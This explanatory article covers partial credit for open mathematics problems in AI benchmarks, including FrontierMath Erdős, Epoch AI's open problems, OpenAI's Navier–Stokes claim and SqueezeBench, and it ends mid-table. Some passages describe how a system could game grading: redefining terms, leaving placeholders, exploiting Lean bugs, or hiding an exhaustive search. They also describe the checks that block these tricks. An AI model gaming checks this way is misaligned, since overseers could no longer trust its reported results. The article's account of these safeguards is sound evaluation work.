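# Partial credit for unsolved problems: milestones, special cases and judged progress

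## What partial credit adds to a problem that is either solved or not

Partial credit for unsolved problems means giving a solver marks for mathematical work that stops short of an answer. Mathematicians have always published partial results, such as a proof that covers some cases of a conjecture or a tighter estimate of a quantity whose exact value is unknown. The interest in scoring them is newer, and comes from researchers using unsolved problems to measure AI systems. Without partial credit, a system that solves none of the problems scores zero, whether it nearly succeeded or made no progress.

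An open problem is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. A full solution is a proof, a disproof or a construction that meets every requirement of the problem as stated. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of such problems, posed one of his first in 1931. The problem is to find how small N can be if there are n different whole numbers between 1 and N such that no two different selections from them add up to the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 2^(n−1)) have this property, so N need be no larger than 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that N cannot be much smaller than this, and is always at least some fixed positive constant times 2^n.

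In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, call this problem probably the longest-standing of Erdős's open problems. Erdős and Leo Moser proved that N must be at least of the order of 2^n/√n, and Tom Bohman later found sets with N at most 0.22002 · 2^n. Neither result settled the problem, because that requires proving either that one constant works for every n or that no constant does.

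Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on how its wording is interpreted. In an earlier project, an AI agent attempted 353 statements drawn from Erdős's problems and resolved nine, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems among them as unambiguously settled. Problem 741 in Bloom's catalogue uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved part of the problem under one reading, proved it under another and left a third open.

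### Checking an answer that nobody had before

No answer key exists for an open problem, so a grader needs another way to recognise a right answer. Some problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. A grader can test these objects with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer without knowing one in advance. HorizonMath, a set of 101 problems, and the collection FrontierMath: Open Problems both use verifiers.

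Adamczewski and Bloom list the drawbacks of using a program to test a proposed object. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Where there is one, passing the test may provide only strong numerical evidence. If no object of the required kind exists, the task is impossible. The method does not work for Erdős's problem of 1931. A program can test one tightly packed set, but no single set can refute the conjecture, because any one set is consistent with it if the constant is small enough.

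Lean, a proof assistant, handles problems like this one. A person or an AI system writes a proof as code, and a trusted core program, the kernel, checks each step mechanically, so the length of the proof hardly matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found while working with the AI system Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and by the next day independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers.

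A Lean check covers only the formal statement, so someone must still confirm that this statement matches the question people meant to ask. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published checks a week later that included this comparison, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. The code can also differ from the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

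Formal proof also takes a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof filled 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the original proof could cite.

### FrontierMath Erdős and the score of zero

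FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark, a fixed test for AI systems, with all-or-nothing scoring. Bloom runs the website erdosproblems.com, which listed 652 open problems in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures from it, covering 65 of the numbered problems, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Using open problems guards against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data or search results contain an answer or most of one. Every system is tested on the same list, and the results cover all of it. These two rules address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI successes and not failures.

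Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, on a machine with Lean, computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It may prove the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A program called Comparator then rebuilds the submission in isolation. It accepts the proof only if it proves the conjecture or its negation exactly as stated, uses only Lean's standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel. A system that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, or leaves a placeholder where a step should be, gets no credit.

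Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126, for a score of 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, scored 0%.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators metered its spending at an older model's rates, which gave every attempt nearly twice the intended budget. With the extra money, Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture by showing that for any positive number ε, there are sets with N at most ε · 2^n. The disproof cost $405 at Astra's real prices, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. This was correct under the rules, but it meant that disproving a 95-year-old conjecture added no more to the score than an attempt that produced nothing.

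How much can anyone infer from a zero on this test? Suppose a system has the same chance p of solving each of the 68 conjectures under these conditions, and that the attempts do not affect one another. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)^68. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) ≈ 0.043.

A system with a true success rate of 4.3% would solve none of the 68 problems about one time in twenty. A score of 0 of 68 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 4.3%, and Astra's own rate was 2.9% (2 of 68). On this evidence, any of the four other systems could be as good as Astra at these problems or unable to solve any of them. The four also can't be ranked against each other, since their scores are identical. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is a little generous. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets,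 which are sets of integers whose pairwise sums all differ, and Bloom allows that a single new insight might settle all seven, though he would find that surprising.

A failed attempt may mean that a system had no useful idea, or that it found a correct argument but ran out of money while writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom give the second possibility as one reason the scores may understate mathematical ability. Luck also plays a part, since Astra resolved Problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts outside the protocol, with larger budgets and varied settings, and across all its attempts it resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The whole effort cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never resolved, and the tally does not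 distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, counts solutions from any source and listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions arrived on 6 October, when OpenAI released a mass of results from an unreleased model, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems to its agents and reported solutions to 372, only 127 of them with Lean code, and it gave no data on the failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). These results are therefore not benchmark scores. The difference in checking matters because all three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

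The September scores are also for systems whose makers have since released newer ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). For models that might have seen the new solutions in training, Epoch AI can filter out the solved problems and compare the models on the rest. By October's count, that would leave 51 problems, and a score of zero on 51 is even less informative than a zero on 68.

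### Milestones, checks and a scoring rule

A partial-credit scheme is meant to record some of the progress that is lost when every unsolved problem scores zero. It consists of a set of milestones, a way to check each one, and a rule for turning the milestones reached into a score or rating. A milestone is a result short of a full solution that the scheme's designers have decided to credit.

Before Astra's disproof, a designer might have set two milestones for Erdős's 1931 problem: a construction that beats Bohman's 0.22002 and a lower bound that grows faster than Erdős and Moser's. Lean could check both. A scoring rule might give one point for each milestone, or give points in proportion to the size of the improvement, and those two rules could rank the same two solvers in opposite orders.

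FrontierMath Erdős was designed without milestones, but it unintentionally includes one. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Systems taking the test must prove or disprove a statement, so Adamczewski and Bloom entered the problem as three conjectures, one for each number. A system that disproved the conjecture that the answer is 5 would earn one sixty-eighth of the total without solving the problem.

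Deliberate schemes draw on five kinds of credit.

| Kind of credit | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted case | A solution with a parameter fixed, the class of objects narrowed or a hypothesis added | Problem 571, a claim about every fraction from 1 up to 2, proved for one family of fractions |
| Better bound | A new record, meaning the best bound proved so far on an unknown quantity | Bohman's 0.22002 · 2^n for Erdős's 1931 problem |
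| Lemma, reduction or conditional proof | A step towards a solution, or a proven link to another unproved claim | A proof that a conjecture implies the famous Collatz conjecture |
| Reproduced partial result | A known result that the solver works out for itself | A system derives afresh the bound that Erdős and Paul Turán published on problem 126 in 1934 |
| Judged progress | A favourable rating from experts or from a model | A referee rates a flawed proof as needing only minor revisions |

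The third row covers lemmas, reductions and conditional proofs. A lemma is an intermediate statement used in a larger proof. A reduction is a proof that solving one problem would solve another, and a conditional proof holds only if some stated, unproved claim is true. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for any of them. Adamczewski and Bloom list the lack of credit for reductions as a limitation, because mathematicians would often treat a proof that a conjecture implies Collatz as the definitive word on that conjecture.

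The referee in the last row comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions mathematicians have answered in their own research but not published. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a proof outright. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that such verdicts are more nuanced than a pass or a fail, but call them subjective and costly to repeat for every new system.

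### Comparing systems and giving warning

People want partial credit to compare systems that solve none of the problems, and to get warning that full solutions are near.

To compare systems, a partial-credit scheme needs only milestones that some systems can reach and others cannot, sound checks, and the same conditions for every system. If one of the four systems that scored zero proved six of ten restricted cases and another proved one, that would be a real difference in what the two can do, even if restricted cases turned out to be useless as a route to the general theorem.

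A partial-credit scheme meant to give early warning of a full solution also needs predictive validity, the degree to which passing a milestone makes a later full solution more likely. A milestone's difficulty and mathematicians' esteem for it do not guarantee this. Testing it requires comparing problems where solvers passed the milestone with problems where they did not, and checking which were later solved.

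The events of autumn 2026 help explain the demand for warning. In September the best system in a controlled test solved 3% of Bloom's list, and by the end of October a quarter of the list had been solved. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a different model and its own procedure. But a reader who took the September table as a forecast would have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

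Milestones might not have helped that reader much. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, states that a graph with enough edges must contain every tree of a given size. Mathematicians had proved it in many special cases. Astra's proof is short and, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, rests on a direct count over orderings of the graph's vertices, without starting from any special case. The 1931 problem is even more awkward, because nobody could be sure before it was solved which kind of progress to reward. A scheme that rewarded stronger lower bounds, as steps towards Erdős's conjecture, would have measured progress towards a proof that cannot exist, while rewarding tighter packings would have pointed towards the disproof.

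## Credit for solving restricted cases

Mathematicians had proved restricted cases of the Erdős–Sós conjecture before Astra. A restricted case asks the same question as the full problem but covers less. A solver can restrict a problem by fixing a parameter, narrowing the class of objects, adding a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion. An open problem in fair division, the study of how to share things among people who value them differently, can be restricted in all four ways.

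Suppose several people, whom researchers call agents, must share objects that nobody can cut up. Each agent puts a number on each object and values a bundle at the sum of its numbers. Some envy is often unavoidable, since two agents who share a single ring will leave one of them with nothing. Researchers therefore look for a weaker kind of fairness. An allocation is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if, whenever one agent envies another, taking any single object out of the envied bundle would end the envy. In symbols,

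v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j \ {g}) for all agents i and j and every object g in A_j,

where A_i is agent i's bundle and v_i gives the value that i puts on a bundle.

Suppose two agents both value a painting at 10 and each of two cups at 1. Giving one agent the painting and a cup, and the other the second cup, is not EFX, because removing the first agent's cup still leaves a painting worth 10 against a cup worth 1. Giving one agent the painting and the other both cups is EFX, because removing the painting leaves the first agent with nothing for the other to envy.

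According to *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whether an EFX allocation always exists is one of the most prominent open problems in fair division. Mathematicians have proved that one always exists for up to three agents, but the case of four or more was still open in mid-2026.

The three-agent theorem fixes a parameter, the number of agents. The open problem already narrows the class of valuations to additive ones, where a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. This excludes a pair of shoes, where each shoe is worth little without the other. A solver could also add a hypothesis, for example that all the agents rank the items in the same order. Logically, adding a hypothesis also narrows the class, so the difference between the two is partly a matter of presentation. A proof that uses such a hypothesis is still different from a conditional proof, which depends on an unproved claim.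 The ranking hypothesis holds for only some groups of agents, and anyone can check which.

A solver could weaken the conclusion by requiring only that removing *some* object ends the envy, instead of *any* object. This version has a short proof for any number of agents. The agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking their favourite among the objects left. To compare agents i and j, we set aside the first object that j picked. For each later object in j's bundle, i had an earlier turn when that object was still available, and chose something i liked at least as much. Matching these picks one by one shows that i does not envy what remains of j's bundle. This argument does not prove that an EFX allocation exists, even for four agents.

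### What a solved case implies

A general proof settles every special case, so a proof that EFX allocations always exist would cover any number of agents. Proofs for every number up to 100 would still leave 101 open, and no finite list of cases would settle the rest unless someone also proved that the list was enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did this for the four-colour theorem in 1976, when they reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and checked it by computer. Without such a reduction, there is no natural percentage to award for solving a few cases, because infinitely many remain.

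A counterexample to a restricted case also disproves the general statement. If someone found a set of objects that four particular agents could not divide in an EFX way, they would have solved the full problem. A designer who sets "four agents" as a milestone therefore doesn't know in advance whether solving it will deserve partial or full marks.

A restricted case can be easy to check once the general problem is written in formal code. EconCSLib, a Lean library for computational economics, states the EFX problem formally, with gaps for the answer (true or false) and the proof. A grader could fix the number of agents at four and use Lean to check the result against the same definitions. Bei and colleagues hope that results for small numbers of agents will accumulate in this way. So far their library contains a checked proof for two agents, while published proofs cover up to three.

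### How Epoch AI chooses its open problems

Some tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems include restricted cases. Epoch AI released a pilot with 14 problems in early 2026 and expanded the collection to 50 on 31 July.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the pilot, each contributor estimates how many mathematicians have seriously tried the problem and guesses how long the person best able to solve it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. In the pilot, these time guesses ran from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, though contributors warned that the guesses might be no better than noise. An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik now reviews each proposal and rejects problems that are not interesting enough.

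A problem must also have an answer that a program can test. Epoch AI wanted to run many systems on many problems without asking mathematicians to read a long proof each time, and it did not trust AI systems to grade advanced proofs. One pilot problem was to find a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetry group is the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial has this symmetry group, but no technique known at the time could find one that does.

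Epoch AI considered using Lean instead but decided against it. The FAQ in its *About FrontierMath* gives three reasons: some of the problems are hard to state in Lean, an AI system might understand the mathematics but fail at the coding, and Lean may still have obscure bugs that the system could exploit.

The rule has a drawback, because a verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. A solver who proved that the object does not exist would answer the mathematical question but have nothing to submit to the verifier. Epoch AI leaves out problems where mathematicians agree that there is nothing to find, such as the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps problems where opinion is divided. One of them amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which concerns whether a certain kind of four-dimensional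 shape is a sphere. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at least 10% of the problems have no answer the verifier could accept, and it hopes the share is below 40%.

### Warm-up, single challenge and full problem

A problem in the pilot could come in up to three versions. The warm-up has an answer mathematicians already know. The single challenge is one specific case that nobody has solved and that is probably too large to solve by trying every possibility. The full problem requires a general method.

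Epoch AI treats a passed warm-up as evidence that a system understands the instructions and knows the subject, not as progress on the open problem. It also uses warm-ups to test the verifiers. The first models it tried generally passed the warm-ups but made no progress on the open versions.

The full problem is harder to grade, because it often requires a construction for every positive integer n, and no program can test them all. Epoch AI therefore requires the solver to submit a program that takes n as input and returns a construction for it, instead of a single construction. The verifier runs this program on a challenge set of integers and tests each result. Epoch AI picks integers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to be feasible. It sells access to the verifiers instead of publishing them, so a solver cannot simply tailor a program to the integers in the set.

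This works as a substitute for a proof because the program cannot look up the answers, which nobody has, or find them by search in the time available. A program that succeeds almost certainly contains a real method, but the method may not be fully general. A construction that works only for even n would pass a challenge set of even numbers, and one that breaks down beyond n = 10,000 would pass any set of smaller numbers. Epoch AI accepts this risk and describes a pass as strong evidence of a general solution, not proof.

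### The hypergraph problem in numbers

One of the pilot problems shows how the three versions differ. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed it from his work on infinite series. A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, and a collection of edges, each of which can be any set of vertices. The aim is to build a hypergraph with as many vertices as possible such that, for any selection of edges, at most n vertices lie in exactly one of the selected edges. Every vertex must lie in at least one edge, since otherwise a solver could add unused vertices that don't count toward n. H(n) is the largest possible number of vertices.

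A small example has vertices 1, 2 and 3 and edges {1,2} and {2,3}. Picking either edge alone gives a count of 2. Picking both also gives 2, because vertex 2 lies in both edges and only 1 and 3 are counted. The count never exceeds 2, so this three-vertex example shows that H(2) is at least 3.

Brian and Paul Larson had already found a construction with k_n vertices for every n, where

k_1 = 1 and k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋.

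The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. To reach n = 20, only a few values are needed:

- k_2 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- k_3 = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5
- k_5 = 2 + 3 + 5 = 10
- k_10 = 5 + 10 + 10 = 25
- k_20 = 10 + 25 + 25 = 60

The general construction therefore gives 60 vertices at n = 20. The tasks in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* all require more vertices than this construction gives.

| Task | What the solver must supply | Margin over k_n | Answer known beforehand? |
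|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | One hypergraph for n = 20 with at least 64 vertices and at most 20 edges | 6.7% | Yes |
| Single challenge | One hypergraph for n = 20 with at least 66 vertices and at most 20 edges | 10% | No |
| Full problem | An algorithm that gives at least c · k_n vertices, for some fixed c above 1 | Any fixed percentage, from n = 15 at the latest | No |

The warm-up and the single challenge differ by only two vertices, and the same check works for both. A computer can go through all 2^20, or about a million, ways to pick some of the 20 edges. But in the single challenge, the solver can no longer recall or rebuild a known example. Blind search will not produce a new one, because each of the 66 vertices can belong to any non-empty selection of the 20 edges, which leaves more than 10^300 different hypergraphs even if the order of the vertices doesn't matter. A solver needs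 some idea of where to look, but doesn't have to understand why the example works or whether it extends to other values of n.

The full problem requires an improvement that keeps pace as n grows, and one good example does not provide it. When n doubles, the recursion takes two copies of the smaller construction and adds n vertices, so k_40 = 20 + 60 + 60 = 140. Suppose a solver could put a 66-vertex hypergraph through the same step. The result would have 20 + 66 + 66 = 152 vertices, which is 8.6% more than k_40, down from 10%. After j doublings the ratio is

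(66 + 10j) / (60 + 10j).

The advantage falls to 3.75% after ten doublings and keeps shrinking towards zero, so no constant c above 1 holds throughout. To solve the full problem, a solver has to improve or replace the doubling step.

Solving the full problem does not guarantee solving the easier tasks. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a formal version of a general solution, has a construction with c = 26/25. At n = 20 this factor guarantees 62.4 vertices, or 63 after rounding up. That would be too few even for the warm-up, although the construction may exceed its guarantee at that n. A hypergraph that passes the single challenge also passes the warm-up, since 66 vertices are more than 64. The full problem requires a smaller improvement that lasts as n grows, while the other two require a larger one at a single n. A solver could therefore pass the full problem and fail the other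 two, or the reverse, so it would be wrong for a scheme to treat the full problem as the highest level of the same task.

The contributor estimated that about ten mathematicians knew the full problem well, that five to ten had seriously tried it, and that an expert might need one to three months to solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first full solution, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether its approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The Lean version, about 6,300 lines long, proves the result for every n, while Epoch AI's verifier could test it only for selected values.

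The solution also went beyond what Epoch AI had asked for. Any constant factor would have been enough, but the new lower bound, combined with Brian and Larson's upper bound, gives the growth rate of H(n) precisely. The "full problem" was therefore a restricted case, with a weakened conclusion, of the larger question of how fast H(n) grows. Whether a result counts as partial depends on how much the person who states the problem asks for.

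### Navier–Stokes and the choice of four statements

The same issue matters much more for the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and div u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution.

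In the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Charles Fefferman (2022) lists several restricted cases that mathematicians had already solved. Flows in two dimensions stay smooth. Flows in three dimensions stay smooth if the initial velocity is small enough, which is an added hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, they stay smooth for at least a short time, which is a weaker conclusion. Fefferman does not regard the two-dimensional theorem as a step towards the prize, writing that it "gives no hint about the three-dimensional case" because the main difficulties do not arise in two dimensions.

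For the prize, he sets out four statements and requires a proof of any one:

- **Statement A:** with no outside force, every smooth initial velocity in three-dimensional space leads to a flow that stays smooth, with bounded energy, for all time.
- **Statement B:** the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **Statement C:** some smooth initial velocity and some smooth outside force exist for which there is no such flow in three-dimensional space.
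- **Statement D:** the same kind of breakdown occurs for periodic flows.

Statements A and C could both be true, since a fluid might never blow up by itself but still do so under exactly the right force. A breakdown without any force would disprove A and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth, but a breakdown that needs a force would leave A open. Forced breakdown is the easier target because the solver can choose the force as well as the initial velocity. Under Fefferman's wording, it is still a full solution. He explains that he wanted to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

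The official Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, is stricter. A solver has to prove both that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical foundation and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in October 2026, and a committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof does not help with the second part, so it is only a partial result.

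### What OpenAI claims to have proved

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved statements C and D. Its theorem, in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit as time approaches 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

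This would be trivial if the force did not have to be smooth. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. The equation then holds automatically, but the force will usually become infinite along with the flow. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave strangely. The prize problem rules out such forces. OpenAI had to find a flow whose separate terms become infinite but cancel so exactly that the leftover force and all its derivatives stay smooth.

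The flow it describes is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin column. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), and its fastest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 0.01. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the column becomes ten times thinner and the speeds grow slightly more than tenfold. The energy in the column still falls to zero, because the column's volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. Around the edge of the column, this flow alone would need an infinite force. OpenAI's construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses there. Their motion carries the missing momentum and cancels the infinite part of the force.

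OpenAI also used restrictions in its search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. It also tried problems it considered easier, including blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. When the agents solved a version of that problem with no outside force, OpenAI moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to work from. The agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

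### How far the proof has been checked

The strongest evidence for the theorem is the Lean proof. The written paper is weaker evidence because it does not match the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) trace the mismatch to individual estimates. In one lemma, the written paper controls the solution of an auxiliary equation with four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a correct Lean proof supports the final theorem but leaves the paper's intermediate steps unchecked, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. A scheme that gave credit for the intermediate steps would have to check them separately. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

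Mathematicians have also tested the result against other theorems. Many of these state that a flow stays smooth as long as some quantity stays within a bound, so in OpenAI's flow each such quantity must exceed its bound. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) checks this for each of its own criteria and calculates by how much each one fails. It treats the forced statements as answered and the unforced ones as open.

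The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to the Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Under the institute's rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted before it considers awarding the prize.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. An unforced breakdown in three-dimensional space would disprove A and prove C, which would also answer the question OpenAI's theorem leaves open. But the proof depends on a file of numerical data that the two had not released by 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists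 may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody outside the team can fully check the proof until they release that file.

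## Credit for improving known bounds

The Navier–Stokes problem is a yes-or-no question, but in many other open problems the goal is to find a quantity, such as the smallest possible size of some object. Mathematicians can make progress on these without settling any case, by proving that the quantity is at least one number and at most another, and then bringing the two numbers closer together.

Golomb rulers are a good example. A Golomb ruler has n marks at whole-number positions, and no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. Let f(n) be the length of the shortest Golomb ruler with n marks. Marks at 0, 1 and 3 measure the distances 1, 2 and 3. The only three-mark ruler of length 2 has its marks at 0, 1 and 2 and measures the distance 1 twice, so f(3) = 3. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 measure every distance from 1 to 6 exactly once. Four marks form six pairs, which need six different distances,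 and a ruler of length 5 has only five, so f(4) = 6.

This kind of reasoning soon becomes impractical. There are about 10^45 ways to place 28 marks on a ruler of length 585. But a bound on f(28) can be easy to check. A valid 28-mark ruler of length 585 proves that f(28) ≤ 585, and a computer can confirm that the ruler is valid by comparing its 378 distances. A lower bound needs an argument that covers all rulers. The simplest is that n marks form n(n − 1)/2 pairs with different distances, so the longest distance, which is the length of the ruler, must be at least n(n − 1)/2. For 28 marks, that gives 378 ≤ f(28).

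Neither step requires knowing f(28), and both bounds hold whatever its value is. Crediting both also removes the need to guess where the answer lies, which was the difficulty with Erdős's 1931 problem.

### How SqueezeBench defines a better bound

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea and released in October 2026. Its ten problems, including Golomb rulers, come from extremal combinatorics, the study of how large or small a finite object can be under given conditions. Each problem defines a function f(n) that has no known general formula and whose values are known only for small n.

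For each problem, SqueezeBench keeps a lower record l and an upper record u, with l(n) ≤ f(n) ≤ u(n) for every n. A record consists of a computable function written in Lean and a proof that it bounds f. It is only the best bound the benchmark has accepted so far, and mathematicians may already have published a better one.

To replace a lower record l with a new function l′, a submitter must prove three statements in Lean:

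- **Valid:** l′(n) ≤ f(n) for every n.
- **Nowhere worse:** l(n) ≤ l′(n) for every n.
- **Somewhere better:** l(n₀) < l′(n₀) for at least one n₀.

For an upper record the inequalities are reversed. The second condition is easier to meet than it looks. If a submitter has a bound b that beats l for large n but is worse for small n, they can define l′(n) as the larger of l(n) and b(n). This function is valid because l and b both are, and it is never worse than l. Proving that b is valid is usually most of the work.

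Comparator, a program that FrontierMath Erdős also uses, checks the proofs here with two independently written kernels. An accepted submission becomes the record that the next one must beat.

Manrique and colleagues do not combine the twenty records into a single score. To compare systems, they recommend giving every system the same starting records and budget, then comparing the bounds they reach, value by value. Counting accepted submissions would reward a system for splitting one improvement into several small ones.

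### The check against exhaustive search

These three conditions leave a loophole, because f is itself a correct bound on f. A submitter could write a program that tries every possible ruler until it finds the shortest. This program gives the exact answer for every n, so it would meet all three conditions and no later submission could beat it. But nobody would learn anything about f(100) from it, because in practice it would never finish.

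SqueezeBench closes the loophole with a speed test. The kernel evaluates each new record at every n up to 100, with a fixed limit on computation for each value. No known algorithm can compute f(n) within that limit for n near 100, so an exhaustive search fails. The limit is in Lean's own units of work, not seconds, so a faster machine makes no difference. A submitter could still add a search that starts only above n = 100, so a maintainer checks the report that comes with each submission for one.

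The speed test has also rejected a useful bound. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three points on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that the largest cap set grows no faster than about 2.756^n, and an AI agent formalised their bound. The agent's first version passed the other checks but exceeded the time limit at every n from 59 to 100, so the next submitter could not have worked out which numbers to beat. The agent rewrote the computation, and SqueezeBench accepted the new version.

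### 142 accepted submissions

Manrique and colleagues started each of the twenty records from a weak bound that was easy to prove, and assigned one AI agent to each record. In the first run, the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and had at most an hour each. They improved every record and had 82 submissions accepted. The time limit stopped sixteen of the agents, so the run doesn't show how far Opus 5 could have got with more time.

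The second run started from those records, with Claude Fable 5.1 working on 19 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 on the lower record for Golomb rulers. These agents had 60 more submissions accepted and improved 19 of the 20 records again. They also had up to about two hours each, more memory and the option of consulting GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between the runs doesn't measure how much better the newer models are. Manrique and colleagues don't present it as a controlled comparison.

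After the second run, ten of the twenty records matched the best published bound in its leading term, which dominates when n is large, up from four after the first. Another record matched the best bound proved by elementary means, and the other nine were still weaker than the best published bounds as n grows.

At most one record improved on published results. The Ruzsa–Szemerédi problem is to find the maximum number of triangles in a graph with n vertices if every edge lies in exactly one triangle. A Fable 5.1 agent proved that this number is at most 140 for n = 50 and at most 529 for n = 100. The best bounds Manrique and colleagues could derive from published work were 144 and 566. They found no publication with the agent's numbers, though one could exist.

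The 142 accepted submissions produced perhaps one new result. The agents could search the web, and many of their gains came from proving published results in Lean. That takes real skill, but the number of accepted submissions is a poor measure of whether the agents can discover anything.

### The gap at 28 marks

The Golomb records show how much of a narrowing gap can come from catching up.

| Stage | Lower record at n = 28 | Upper record at n = 28 | Gap at n = 28 | Gap at n = 100 |
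|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting bounds | 378 | 43,065 | 42,687 | 1,984,851 |
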